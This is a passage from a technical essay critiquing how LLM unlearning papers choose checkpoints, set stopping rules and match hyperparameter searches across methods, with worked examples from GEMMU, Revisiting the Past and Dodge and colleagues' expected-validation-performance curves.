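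*ShadowBench* combines thresholds with a search for the most forgetting. Each method ran at several learning rates for up to three epochs, with a checkpoint after each epoch. The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest perplexity on the forget set among those that no longer name the forgotten person and have not collapsed. A deployer could follow this rule because it requires only the model, the forget set and some ordinary text. But the published choices often differ from what the two perplexities imply. For NPO on Llama-3-8B, the selected checkpoint had a forget perplexity of 6,730 and a utility perplexity of 82.3. The previous checkpoint in the same run was better on both, at 9,512 and 77.3. In four of the six combinations of model and method, an unselected checkpoint under the utility perplexity limit of 100 had a higher forget perplexity than the selected one. These unselected checkpoints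 may have failed the check for the name or for broken text, but the results table does not include either outcome.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest forget perplexity also affects the paper's conclusion that Llama forgets only through severe damage to its weights. With gradient ascent, the selected checkpoint had a utility perplexity of 57.6, up from 4.7 before unlearning. Another checkpoint had a utility perplexity of only 14.9 and a forget perplexity above 4,000. If that checkpoint also suppressed the name, selecting for sufficient forgetting instead of the most forgetting would have produced a much less damaged model.

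### Closeness to the retrained model

Partohaghighi and colleagues use a dual stopping rule for their image and tabular classifiers. A run ends when either of two conditions holds, or when it reaches the maximum number of steps:

- The weights are less than 0.0001 away from their original values.
- The predictions are close enough to the retrained model's on every forget-set example. The limit is 0.05 in the main experiments and 0.22 in a test of sensitivity to settings.

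The paper describes the second condition as an optional extra for analysis because it requires the retrained model, but its list of experimental settings includes that condition.

It is also the only condition likely to end a run. The first condition could only stop a run that had barely started. In the 120-step runs described above, the weights had moved by 0.013 with SRAGU and 0.018 with AGU after 20 steps, over a hundred times that condition's limit, and they never moved back.

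In the sensitivity test, the results table gives two figures for each method for how often the retrained-model condition ended a run, 18 and 12 per cent for AGU and 77 and 84 per cent for SRAGU. By either figure, most SRAGU runs stopped once they had come close to the retrained model, while most AGU runs continued to the step limit. In the longer trajectories, AGU got worse after step 60. The same stopping rule can therefore turn a small advantage in reaching the target into a larger one in the final scores.

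However, these rates do not fit the other results. A run that stops as soon as its distance reaches 0.22 should report a distance just below 0.22, but SRAGU's averages were between 0.028 and 0.046. AGU's averages were all below 0.22 too, although more than 80 per cent of its runs supposedly never got that low. The rates are weak evidence about either method until someone explains these discrepancies.

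### A rule computed on validation data

*H2DF* (Yao, 2026) proposes a method that moves the prediction loss on each forget-set example toward a target range instead of raising it without limit. The range comes from the losses on similar texts that the model never trained on. For the MUSE news articles, it runs from the median of those losses to the 90th percentile. The method raises a loss that is below the range, as gradient ascent does, and lowers one that is above it.

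Yao chose the stopping point with 200 validation examples. Let r_t be the share of them whose loss is still below the bottom of their range at checkpoint t. The selected checkpoint is

$$t^* = \arg\min_t |r_t - 0.5|$$

or the saved checkpoint where this share is closest to half. Yao calls the rule a practical heuristic and fixed it before the full evaluation, so the final test scores did not influence the choice. The TOFU runs did not use it and had a fixed length of 500 steps.

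Half is a sensible target because the range starts at the median. If the model treated the forget set like unseen text, about 50 per cent of examples would fall below the range, 40 per cent inside it and 10 per cent above it. The table compares this ideal with two checkpoints from the same run and with a version of the method without the upper limit.

| Model | Below range (%) | Inside (%) | Above (%) | Retain-set loss |
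|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like unseen text | 50 | 40 | 10 | – |
| H2DF, step 40 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 1.60 |
| H2DF, step 50 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 56.0 | 1.85 |
| No upper limit, step 40 | 43.5 | 9.5 | 47.0 | 1.79 |
| No upper limit, step 50 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 79.5 | 2.17 |

The rule selects step 40 for H2DF. With 200 examples, the standard error of a share near one half is about 3.5 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference between 57.5 and 28.0 per cent. Stopping ten steps earlier also avoids a substantial rise in retain-set loss. But the selected model is still far from the ideal, because three times as many examples as intended are above the range, which a rule based on one share cannot detect.

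The rule also selects a checkpoint when none is suitable. With another random seed, 93 per cent of examples were still below the range at step 50, the last step, and the rule selected that checkpoint anyway. A tolerance would help. If no checkpoint has this share between, say, 40 and 60 per cent, the experimenter reports that the run failed or extends it. Yao ran the official MUSE evaluation only for the seed that stopped at step 40, so those scores do not reflect the failure.

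The rule needs comparable unseen text, which a deployer can often find, but it doesn't need a retrained model. It may favour H2DF over the baselines, because it measures progress towards targets that only H2DF trains on. Even so, SimNPO had more examples inside the range than H2DF (14.4 per cent against 13.1) and a lower retain-set loss.

Researchers can also use validation data to set the strength of unlearning without changing the length of the run. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) scales the change in weights by a factor α, and chooses α by a validation search for its own method and for the others. Using a small α serves much the same purpose as stopping early.

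### Different epochs for different columns

If a paper picks the best epoch separately for each column of a table, Method A from the example could have a forget accuracy of 2 per cent, a utility of 0.69 and a forget quality of 0.31. These numbers come from epochs 10, 1 and 3, and no single model has all of them. Every number in a row should come from the same checkpoint, at least when the columns describe the same unlearning request.

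Choosing a different epoch for each forget set is more defensible, because a deployer also handles each request separately. Chew and colleagues choose an epoch for each subset of their benchmark using training examples, and Ożóg and colleagues choose one for each brand using validation prompts. Making these choices on test scores can inflate the results. Suppose ten epochs are equally good, with independent noise of 0.03 on each of four subsets. Picking the best epoch for each subset inflates the average by about 0.046, by the calculation for the best of many scores. Picking one epoch by its average over all four subsets inflates it by half as much, because averaging first reduces the noise. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their noise, so the actual inflation would be lower in both cases.

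A paper can avoid this by fixing either the epoch or the stopping rule before testing. A fixed epoch is simpler, but the right stopping point varies between data sets and even between seeds. The rule in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* stopped after an average of 80.4 steps on TOFU (with a standard deviation of 6.5 across seeds), 69.3 on the MUSE news articles (16.7) and 40.0 on the books (zero). Stopping every run at 70 steps would, by this rule, be far too late for the books and too early or too late for some of the news runs. Steady stopping times make the rule's results easier to reproduce, though they don't prove that it stops at the right moment.

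A frozen rule will usually score worse than the best epoch chosen afterwards, and the loss can differ between methods. In the ten-epoch example, requiring a utility of at least 0.65 leaves A with a forget accuracy of 60 per cent, compared with 43 at its best forget quality. For B the figures are 51 and 44. A therefore loses 17 points of forgetting under the rule and B loses 7, though both keep more utility. A's larger loss is a real disadvantage, because a deployer would face it too. An experimenter can report the frozen rule's result as the main score and the best epoch's result beside it, noting that finding that epoch required the test data or the retrained model.

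## Giving every method an equal search

A frozen stopping rule determines which checkpoint to use from each run, but not how many runs each method gets or with which settings. A larger search gives a method a real advantage that held-out data does not remove, so the searches have to match. Experimenters can match them in several ways, and the choice can favour one method over another.

### How one method ends up better tuned

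The simplest way to bias a comparison toward a new method is to tune only that method and run the older ones at the settings in their original papers. Those settings usually suit a different model or forget set. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which seeks to avoid repeated tuning, warns that configurations tuned on one model or dataset often fail on others. When Yüce and colleagues moved from TOFU to RWKU, they started each method's search from its TOFU settings, but not always from its TOFU learning rate, because earlier work had found that some methods need much smaller rates on RWKU.

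Published values are still useful as a starting point. Peleg and colleagues started with values from an earlier paper on a similar dataset, then tuned the learning rate, followed by the retain weight, for each of nine baselines. Because they reused the tuned settings on other topics and models, methods whose settings transfer well had an advantage there.

Running every method with the same configuration is less fair than it looks. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses common settings for most of its eleven methods, including a learning rate of 0.00001. Two of the methods, gradient ascent and CEU, destroyed the model's utility over the full ten epochs, so the experimenters stopped them after 1 to 2.5 epochs. A collapse is easy to notice and correct by hand, but a method that forgets too little at the shared rate just looks weak and is less likely to be adjusted. Of eight earlier benchmarks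 for models with image input, Chew and colleagues classify five as using one configuration for all methods and two as tuning each method, and they found no settings listed for the eighth.

Tuning can also be unequal when every method is tuned. One method may get a narrower range of learning rates or fewer saved checkpoints per run, or a new component may get a second search. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* tuned the baselines, then added its extra loss term and searched over three choices specific to that term. The baselines got no further trials, so some of the improvement could come from the additional search.

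The tuning an inventor does before the official search begins is the hardest to count. Over several months, the inventor will try different losses, layers and schedules and keep whatever scores well on the benchmark, but the paper lists only the final grid. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much tuning a published score represents by retuning the model with random search and calculating how many trials it takes, on average, for the best one to match that score. On SciTail, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed 2 trials. DGEM, the method proposed in the same paper as the dataset, needed 20. With larger budgets, all four models tested on SciTail did substantially better than their published scores. BiDAF, a question-answering model, took about 55 trials to match its published score, or 18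 days on one GPU. These numbers depend on the search ranges, and an expert tuning by hand may have needed fewer runs. But the gap between 2 and 20 suggests that DGEM had received more tuning than the baseline.

### What tuning each method changed in GEMMU

The most direct evidence about unlearning comes from Chew and colleagues' benchmark, GEMMU. RMU beat KL-regularised ascent at a shared learning rate of 0.00001 but lost to it at 0.00005. "I don't know" training worked at only one of four rates, 0.0002, and had almost no effect at half that rate.

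Chew and colleagues then searched separately for each method's best settings. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of their two models, the selected learning rates ranged from 0.000001 for gradient ascent to 0.0002 for "I don't know" training, a factor of 200, so no shared rate could have suited both. KL-regularised ascent and RMU had the same best rate, 0.00005, so the second of the two shared-rate comparisons was fair to that pair. An experimenter who had tried only one rate could not have known whether to trust the comparison.

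The table gives the results after this search. Each score is the average performance on the retain set minus that on the forget set, calculated from published results on held-out examples. The configurations are the distinct ones implied by the published search ranges.

| Method | Configurations | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| SCRUB | 6 | 31.1 | 59.0 |
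| "I don't know" training | 4 | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL-regularised ascent | 4 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| RMU | 6 | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU | 4 | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| NPO | 6 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

(SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. MANU prunes neurons that matter more for the forget set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers.)

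Chew and colleagues conclude that two of the oldest and simplest methods, gradient difference and SCRUB, are the strongest. The evidence is good for gradient difference, which came first on one model and second on the other. The evidence for SCRUB comes mainly from Qwen, since it came fourth on LLaVA. MANU, published in 2025, had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, but here it trails by 57 points on LLaVA and 32 on Qwen. Tuning may explain only part of that reversal, because GEMMU, unlike the earlier benchmark, tests on held-out images and uses real-world knowledge instead of invented facts.

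There are other reasons for caution. Chew and colleagues think the sensitivity to settings partly reflects the difficulty of unlearning in models with image input, so reversals may be rarer with text alone. They trained small added weight matrices instead of the full models. They also used only one random seed, so we can't tell whether SCRUB's 5-point lead on Qwen would hold up in a rerun, and the 0.1-point gap between "I don't know" training and RMU is not evidence that either is better.

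They also varied one setting at a time. For SCRUB, they tried three values of its forget weight at a learning rate of 0.00001, then kept one value while they tried four learning rates. The selected rate was 0.0001 on both models, ten times the rate used to compare the weights. They never tried the two rejected weights at that rate, where one of them might have done better than the weight they kept. The RMU search has the same gap, because its selected rate was five times the one used to compare steering coefficients.

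A more serious problem is that 12 of the 16 selected learning rates lie at one end of the range searched, 11 of them at the top, so the best rates may well lie outside it. For KL-regularised ascent on Qwen, the search stopped at 0.00002, although the same method had done best at 0.00005 on LLaVA. Unlearning at the selected rate hardly changed the model, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions about forget-set images went from 88.82 to 88.81 per cent. The method's seventh place on Qwen may therefore be due to a narrow search, the kind of error GEMMU was meant to correct. One more run at 0.00005 would have tested this.

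### What to match

In GEMMU, Chew and colleagues tried four or six configurations per method, but they scored every training run after each of its eight epochs. This gave gradient difference 32 candidates and RMU 48. MANU prunes the model instead of training it, so it has no epochs and had only 4 candidates. Checkpoints from one run are not independent tries, but they still give a method more chances to score well. An experimenter can allow for this by matching both the number of runs and the number of checkpoints per run.

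Two methods given the same number of runs can still use very different amounts of computing. Suppose an epoch takes 2 minutes for gradient ascent and 4 for gradient difference, which also trains on retain examples, and scoring the checkpoint after each epoch takes 3 minutes for either method. An eight-epoch run then takes 40 minutes for gradient ascent and 56 for gradient difference, so four hours allow six runs of gradient ascent or four of gradient difference. Without scoring, the same four hours would allow fifteen or seven. A budget in hours should therefore include evaluation, which can take longer than the unlearning itself. However, a budget in hours puts a method with a slow implementation at a disadvantage, even if someone could easily speed it up.

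Some methods also have more settings to search than others. Dorna and colleagues allocated 27 tuning trials to each of the eight methods they compared on TOFU, a much closer match than in most papers, though their published grids contain slightly fewer configurations for three of the methods.

| Method | Values tried | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, "I don't know" training | 5 learning rates × 4 retain weights | 20 |
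| SimNPO | 3 learning rates × 2 values of each of three other settings | 24 |
| NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO | 3 learning rates × 3 retain weights × 3 values of β | 27 |
| RMU | 3 learning rates × 3 steering coefficients × 3 layers | 27 |
| UNDIAL | 3 learning rates × 3 retain weights × 3 values of β | 27 |

The difference between 20 and 27 candidates hardly matters. If the candidates are equally good and their noise is independent, the larger number raises the average excess of the best score from 1.87σ to about 2.0σ, an increase of 0.004 when σ is 0.03. The spacing of the hyperparameter values matters more. Gradient difference had five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005, while NPO had three in the same range. UNDIAL had three between 0.00001 and 0.0003, so its best rate could be much further from any value tried.

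The contrast is sharper for a method with only one setting. If that setting is a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.0001, 27 values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale will always include one within 10 per cent of the best rate. For a method with three settings, a grid of 27 trials covers only three values of each. Its learning rates are then a factor of 10 apart, and the best one may be about three times higher or lower than the nearest value tried. In GEMMU, changing the learning rate by a factor of two was enough to make "I don't know" training fail.

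Drawing configurations at random helps, because 27 trials then include 27 different learning rates. But a trial still succeeds only if all its settings have good values. If a quarter of each setting's range works well and the settings don't interact, a trial succeeds with probability 1/4 for a method with one setting and 1/64 for a method with three. After 27 trials, the chance of at least one success is over 99.9 per cent with one setting and 35 per cent with three. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 11 trials with one setting and 191 with three.

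Trying the same number of values for each setting would equalize coverage, but it would give the second method more trials, which is the imbalance that a matched search was supposed to prevent. I doubt that any single number of trials can provide both equal effort and equal coverage, so experimenters have to choose between them.

<br>

An unequal search can still support a conclusion when the method with the smaller search wins, because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving that method more trials would not change the result. When the method with the larger search wins, its lead may come from the method or from the extra search. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, gradient difference tied with MIP-Editor for the highest overall score, with 9 configurations to MIP-Editor's 27, so an equal search would probably favour gradient difference. SCRUB's lead over gradient difference on Qwen is harder to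 interpret, because SCRUB had the larger search. This reasoning assumes that extra trials never make the selected model worse, but Cawley and Talbot showed that they can when the selection score is noisy.

### Reporting a score for every budget

An experimenter can report results for a range of search budgets instead of choosing one. Dodge and colleagues propose plotting the expected best validation score after n random trials, for every n up to the number of trials run. The curve needs no new runs because it uses the scores from the original search.

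Suppose the search consisted of B random trials, with validation scores sorted from the lowest, v₍₁₎, to the highest, v₍B₎. A random draw from these scores falls among the lowest i with probability i/B, and n draws all do so with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The expected best of n is then

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)} \left[ \left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n \right]$$

where the bracket is the chance that the best of the n draws is score number i.

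Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It lets the same trial appear twice among the n draws, which makes it easier to miss the best one. Their corrected version counts only groups of n different trials:

$$\hat U_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} v_{(i)} \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

In an invented example, method A scores 0.50, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60 in five random trials, and method B scores 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70. There are ten ways to pick three of B's trials. The best score is 0.70 in six of them, 0.55 in three and 0.30 in one, so the corrected estimate for three trials is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.615.

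| Trials | A, corrected | B, corrected | A, original | B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.360 | 0.556 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.615 | 0.584 | 0.559 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.670 | 0.589 | 0.602 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.630 |

By the corrected estimate, A is the better choice with one or two trials, and B is better with three or more. The original estimate puts B ahead only from the fourth trial. The shortfall grows with the spread of a method's scores, so the original formula most underestimates methods that are difficult to tune. Tang and colleagues give a realistic case based on two networks that classify documents, one of which was harder to tune but better after enough trials. With 25 trials for each network, the original estimate on average wrongly ranked the harder-to-tune network below the other for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

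Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accept the proof but still recommend the original formula. In their simulations with 30 trials, the corrected estimate varied more from one search to the next, and the original was closer to the true value overall. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 trials each, the original formula also picked the worse one less often. But they made that comparison at n = B, where the corrected estimate is just the highest score observed. At smaller n it averages over many groups of trials and should be steadier. With 100 trials, the two estimates were very similar. The choice of formula therefore matters much less if an experimenter runs more trials than the largest budget of interest. With few trials and one method that is much harder to tune, the corrected formula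 seems safer.

Curves cross in real comparisons too. In their 2019 paper, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network did after that. Measuring the budget in time would move the crossing, because training took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU. The network needed 16 trials, or more than ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5 per cent. The 50 logistic regression trials take less than a minute and a half in total, and they found a model with 39.8 per cent accuracy.

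Both formulas assume that trials are independent draws from the same ranges, so checkpoints from one run cannot each count as a trial. For unlearning, a trial could be one random configuration with a stopping rule fixed in advance. Searches that use earlier results to pick the next trial, such as the first stage of the search by Yüce and colleagues, also violate the assumption. A completed grid can still be used if the curve describes picking n of its configurations at random. The corrected formula then gives the exact average best score for those picks, and researchers who have already run a full grid can report it without running more trials.

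The curve still includes the luck of selection, because it reports the same validation scores used to pick the winning trial. Replacing each validation score in the sum with the same configuration's held-out score removes that luck. The weights stay the same, since the winner is still picked by validation score. Suppose B's three best configurations score 0.62, 0.56 and 0.31 on held-out questions, and A's score 0.58, 0.58 and 0.55. The expected held-out result after three trials is then 0.571 for B and 0.577 for A, so B's apparent lead at that budget disappears.

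With only a few dozen trials, the curves are uncertain. Tang and colleagues found that 95 per cent intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, a common method, contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time at a budget of 20 trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability, whatever the distribution of scores. If the bands of two methods overlap at the budgets that matter, the experimenter needs more trials before concluding that one is better.

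### Ease of tuning as a merit

When two curves cross, the better method depends on how much tuning the user can do. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that comparisons should take this into account. They studied optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. They imagine one optimizer that performs best at its ideal setting but poorly at almost all others, and another that has a slightly worse best result but performs well over a wide range of settings. A comparison of best results favours the first, but someone who can run only a handful of trials would probably do better with the second.

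Ease of tuning is not enough to judge a method by, because an optimizer that performs equally badly at every setting needs no tuning. The same is true of an unlearning method that never changes the model. A curve of expected best scores avoids this problem because it shows both how quickly a method improves with tuning and how good it becomes.

Teja S and colleagues tested optimizers on nine tasks. For Adam, a popular optimizer, they tuned either all the settings or only the learning rate, with the rest at recommended values. On the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results for budgets of up to 16 trials. With larger budgets, the full search became more competitive and did better on some tasks. Across all the tasks, however, tuning only the learning rate was the most likely to give the best result at every budget they examined. Someone with few trials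 to tune an unlearning method with three settings might likewise do better to fix two of them. A comparison could include that simplified version as a separate entry.

This argument is strongest when someone must unlearn repeatedly. *UnlearningSoup* attributes a substantial part of the practical burden of unlearning to repeated tuning. A company that handles new deletion requests every month should care about results after the first few trials. A developer removing weapons-related knowledge once, from a model that millions of people will use, can justify a long search and should care more about results after many trials.

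### Cost, search ranges and expertise

Matched searches take a lot of compute for large models. Dorna and colleagues report a 15-minute turnaround for their TOFU model with 1 billion parameters. If each configuration takes that long, the 199 in their published grids take about 50 hours on one GPU, which most research groups can manage. If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same grids would take about 400 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 3,500 for one with 70 billion.

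A group without enough compute for this can cut the number of trials equally for every method. A small equal budget favours methods that are easy to tune, which is reasonable if users will have small budgets too, but the paper should then limit its conclusion to such budgets. Another option is to use less compute per trial. Yüce and colleagues did this with one-epoch runs on RWKU, but tuned the learning rate in full-length runs because one epoch is an unreliable guide to the right rate. Shortened trials therefore suit some hyperparameters better than others, and a shortcut that works for one method may mislead for another.

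Giving every method the same number of trials also doesn't determine which ranges to search. Dodge and colleagues concede that "there may be no simple way" to make a comparison fair, partly because researchers have learned better ranges for familiar methods. This can put a new method at a disadvantage, whereas the usual worry is that the new method is favoured. A rule set in advance would reduce the role of judgement. For example, whenever any method's best value lies at the end of its range, the experimenter extends that range by one step and counts the extra run. In GEMMU, this rule would have extended 12 of the 16 learning-rate searches, including the one for KL-regularised ascent on Qwen.

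Teja S and colleagues went further and treated the search distribution as part of the optimizer. They first ran a wide random search, kept the configurations that came within 20 per cent of the best result, and fitted a distribution to the values of each setting. They did not count this step towards the tuning budget, because others can reuse the distributions. But they used largely the same tasks to fit the distributions and to compare the optimizers, so the distributions reflected the benchmark. With unlearning, an experimenter could fit the distributions on some forget requests and compare the methods on others. Developers could also publish a recommended distribution with each new method, as Teja S and colleagues suggest for optimizers.

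Experts will probably still tune their own method better than anyone else's. Automatic search removes some of that advantage because they can no longer adjust a disappointing run by hand, but their knowledge still shapes the ranges and the design. Independent comparisons help, though outsiders may run a method badly. NPO's last place on both GEMMU models might reflect the method or a poor choice of ranges, and its inventors would be well placed to judge which. Comparisons are also not always fully independent. *OpenUnlearning* ranked eight methods, including AltPO, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, although it gave AltPO no more trials than most of the others.

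Results from a competent outsider are arguably more relevant to someone choosing a method, since the inventor won't be there to tune it. The informal tuning during development is harder to correct for, because no search budget can undo months of design choices based on results from one benchmark. The best available test uses a forget request that played no part in the method's development and runs a new search of the same size for every method, including the old ones.

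## Checking the tuning behind a published comparison

Most of the problems described so far leave traces in a published paper, usually in an appendix on hyperparameters or implementation. A reader can check for them in this order:

1. Find the values tried for each method, including the new one. If the appendix omits them, the code may contain configuration files, though the defaults in a repository aren't always the settings behind a table.
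2. Multiply the values out to get the number of configurations per method, then multiply by the checkpoints scored in each run to get the number of candidates. Keep both numbers, because checkpoints from one run are not independent tries.
3. Find the score and the questions that decided which candidate to report, and compare them with those in the results table.
4. Look for repeated seeds, and for whether the search had already used them.
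5. Compare each chosen value with the range searched. A value at the end of its range suggests that a better one may lie outside.

The results can also suggest that a baseline was poorly tuned. A baseline that forgets little and keeps all its utility probably needed stronger settings, while one that scores worse than the model it started from on the metric it was supposed to improve needed weaker ones.

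### The search behind *Revisiting the Past*

*Revisiting the Past* proposes MSA (model state arithmetic), which needs a copy of the model saved before the model was trained on the forget set. The experimenter trains this copy on the forget set, records how its weights change, and subtracts α times that change from the final model's weights. The experimenter can also train the saved copy on part of the retain set and add β times the resulting change.

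The appendix gives TOFU grids for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. Baselines ran for five epochs on the larger model and ten on the smaller, and every epoch counted as a candidate.

| Method | Training configurations, 8B | Candidates, 8B | Training configurations, 1B | Candidates, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1 | 15 or 18 | 1 | 25 |
| Task vectors | 1 | 15 or 18 | 1 | 25 |
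| NPO | 4 | 20 | 6 | 60 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 15 | 6 | 60 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| SatImp | 2 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| RMU | 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

(Task vectors work like MSA, but the experimenter computes the change from the final model, which has already learned the forget set.)

The number of cases for MSA on the larger model is uncertain. The text gives 15, but the printed grid has six values of α and three of β, which makes 18. The α value of 1.0 may be a misprint, because the smaller model's list is the same except that it lacks 1.0, and removing it from the larger model's grid would leave 15 cases. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

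The methods have roughly the same number of candidates on the larger model, but the ten for gradient difference come from two training runs. These runs differ only in the retain weight (2 or 4) and use a learning rate of 0.00001, the lowest of the five that Dorna and colleagues tried for the same method on the same benchmark. RMU also had two runs at this rate, and its grid doesn't vary the layer or the steering coefficient.

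MSA had only one training configuration, so its training was no better tuned than the baselines'. Its advantage is that α and β can be changed without further training, so adjusting the strength of unlearning in small steps takes little compute. The baselines could have had the same control, because an experimenter can scale the weight change from any unlearning run. The paper does this in a side experiment for baselines trained from an earlier copy of the model, but not for the standard versions in the main comparison. Scaling the standard versions' existing weight changes by the same values of α would require only evaluations, with no further training.

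On the smaller model, most baselines had 60 candidates and at least three training configurations, while MSA had 25 candidates and one configuration. MSA still did better on the measure the paper emphasises most, the share of forget-set questions on which an unlearned model's answer is closest to the retrained model's. On the largest forget set, the better of two MSA versions scored 0.44 and the best baseline scored 0.28. With 400 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.03. This result is much stronger evidence for MSA than the one on the larger model, where one MSA version scored 0.45 and NPO scored 0.38 after a narrower search.

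Task vectors were tuned over the same grid as MSA, so comparing the two is also informative. On the larger model, task vectors scored 0.27 on that measure and kept only 0.51 of the retain-set answers, while the same MSA version kept 0.92. This supports the paper's central claim that an earlier copy gives a better estimate of what to subtract. However, the task-vector model looks over-unlearned, because it lost half its retain-set answers and its extraction strength fell below the retrained model's (0.03 against 0.07). The smallest α in the grid was 0.5, and trying 0.25 would show whether the grid started too high.

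### What the selection score rewards

To score a model's answers, GPT-4o picked the closest match to each one from the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several wrong answers. For the forget set, let F be the share of questions where the closest match is not the true answer, and R the share where it is the retrained model's. K is the share of retain-set questions where the closest match is either the true answer or the retrained model's. With U for utility and E for extraction strength, the selection score is a weighted geometric mean:

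$$S = \left(U^2 \, F \, R^2 \, K \, (1-E)^2\right)^{1/8}$$

The published formula instead raises e to one eighth of the product in brackets. The discrepancy is harmless because both formulas rank candidates in the same order.

The geometric mean of the published results for the larger model is 0.68 for the MSA version that starts from the instruction-tuned model, 0.63 for NPO and 0.50 for RMU. RMU scores lowest because its R is only 0.12, which the paper attributes to frequent refusals. Leaving out R and keeping the other weights the same gives 0.80 for RMU, 0.77 for this version of MSA and 0.75 for NPO. RMU may therefore be the better method for someone who doesn't mind refusals.

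The comparison used the same selection score for every method, so giving R double weight did not make the tuning unequal. But computing R requires the retrained model's answers, even on a validation split, so it is one of the metrics that Dorna and colleagues rule out for tuning.

Forget quality was not used in the selection, so it can serve as a reserved metric. An MSA version had the highest forget quality in three of four comparisons on the Llama models. In the other, on the smaller model with the largest forget set, RMU scored 0.94 and task vectors 0.86, while the two MSA versions scored 0.28 and 0.02. The better MSA version also varied between comparisons, and taking the higher of the two scores each time gives MSA an extra chance to rank first.

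### What the validation split protects

The experimenters used 15 per cent of the evaluation questions to choose settings and 85 per cent for testing. If the forget-set questions were split in the same proportions, TOFU's three forget sets have 6, 30 and 60 questions for choosing settings, and 34, 170 and 340 for testing.

The published scores don't fit those test sets. For the smallest forget set, the table includes shares of 0.60 and 0.33. The nearest possible shares with 34 questions are 0.59 and 0.32, but 24 and 13 out of 40 give both printed values. The percentages beside the scores compare each method with the best one or with the retrained model. For the other two forget sets, these percentages fit 200 and 400 questions but not 170 and 340. The reported scores therefore seem to cover each whole forget set, including the validation questions.

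Including the validation questions in the reported score probably matters little. For a share near 40 per cent, the standard error on 60 questions is 6.3 points, so the best of 20 equally good and independent candidates would be about 12 points too high on the validation questions. Those questions make up only 15 per cent of the total, so the reported score would be 1.8 points too high, or 1.6 points with 15 candidates. These two errors nearly cancel when comparing methods, and both would be smaller if the checkpoints were correlated. Even with the overlap, the split removes most of the excess that would come from selecting on all the questions.

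The smallest forget set, however, has only six validation questions, so one answer changes F or R by 17 points, and the forgetting part of the selection score can hardly distinguish 60 candidates. MSA also has no lead on this set. Its two versions have an R of 0.38 and 0.35, while NPO and task vectors both have 0.40.

The split between tuning and test questions does not remove other sources of uncertainty. Both sets of questions belong to the same forget request, and the unlearning runs train on all of them. The paper reports no repeated seeds, so the spread between runs is unknown. It lists the values tried but not the values chosen, so readers can't check whether the best values were at the edge of a grid. It gives no TOFU grid for OLMo-2-7B, the model in its first results table.

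To test the TOFU result on the 8-billion-parameter model, someone could reuse the baseline grids from the smaller model. This would take 27 training runs of ten epochs instead of 13 runs of five. A smaller test would extend the search only for NPO, since NPO came closest to MSA.

### One configuration per baseline

The searches on the paper's two other benchmarks were much smaller. RESTOR trains a model on documents containing false information about well-known people and things, then measures whether unlearning restores the correct knowledge. Each baseline had a single configuration and five checkpoints, and MSA had four values of α. The researchers chose among them using 10 per cent of the 1,051 questions.

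Llama-3.1-8B answered 64.8 per cent of the questions correctly before training on the false documents and 44.3 per cent afterwards. Gradient difference lowered this to 26.1 per cent, even though the experimenters could choose the best of five epochs by validation accuracy. A tiny learning rate would have left the model near 44 per cent, so even a crude search should have avoided most of this drop. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU also all left OLMo-2-7B less accurate than it was before unlearning, so these results are weak evidence of how well the baselines can perform.

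MSA scored 64.0 per cent on Llama, but that version started from the same instruction-tuned model that the benchmark uses as its ideal. Training that model on the false documents again and subtracting the change should produce something close to the ideal model, whatever the merits of the method. The version that started from the earlier base model scored 59.4 per cent, which is more convincing and still 10 points above the best baseline. More tuning might narrow the gap, but it can't give the baselines the information in an earlier copy of the model.

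On the MUSE books, MSA had 12 candidates and each baseline had five, again from one configuration. The printed selection score is also multiplied by (1 − k)², where k is the model's score on retain-set questions, so it rewards candidates that have lost the knowledge they should keep. The accompanying text describes the opposite aim, so this may be a misprint. A reader can check the code, and if it contains the same term, the experimenters should select the models again.

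### Four other recent papers

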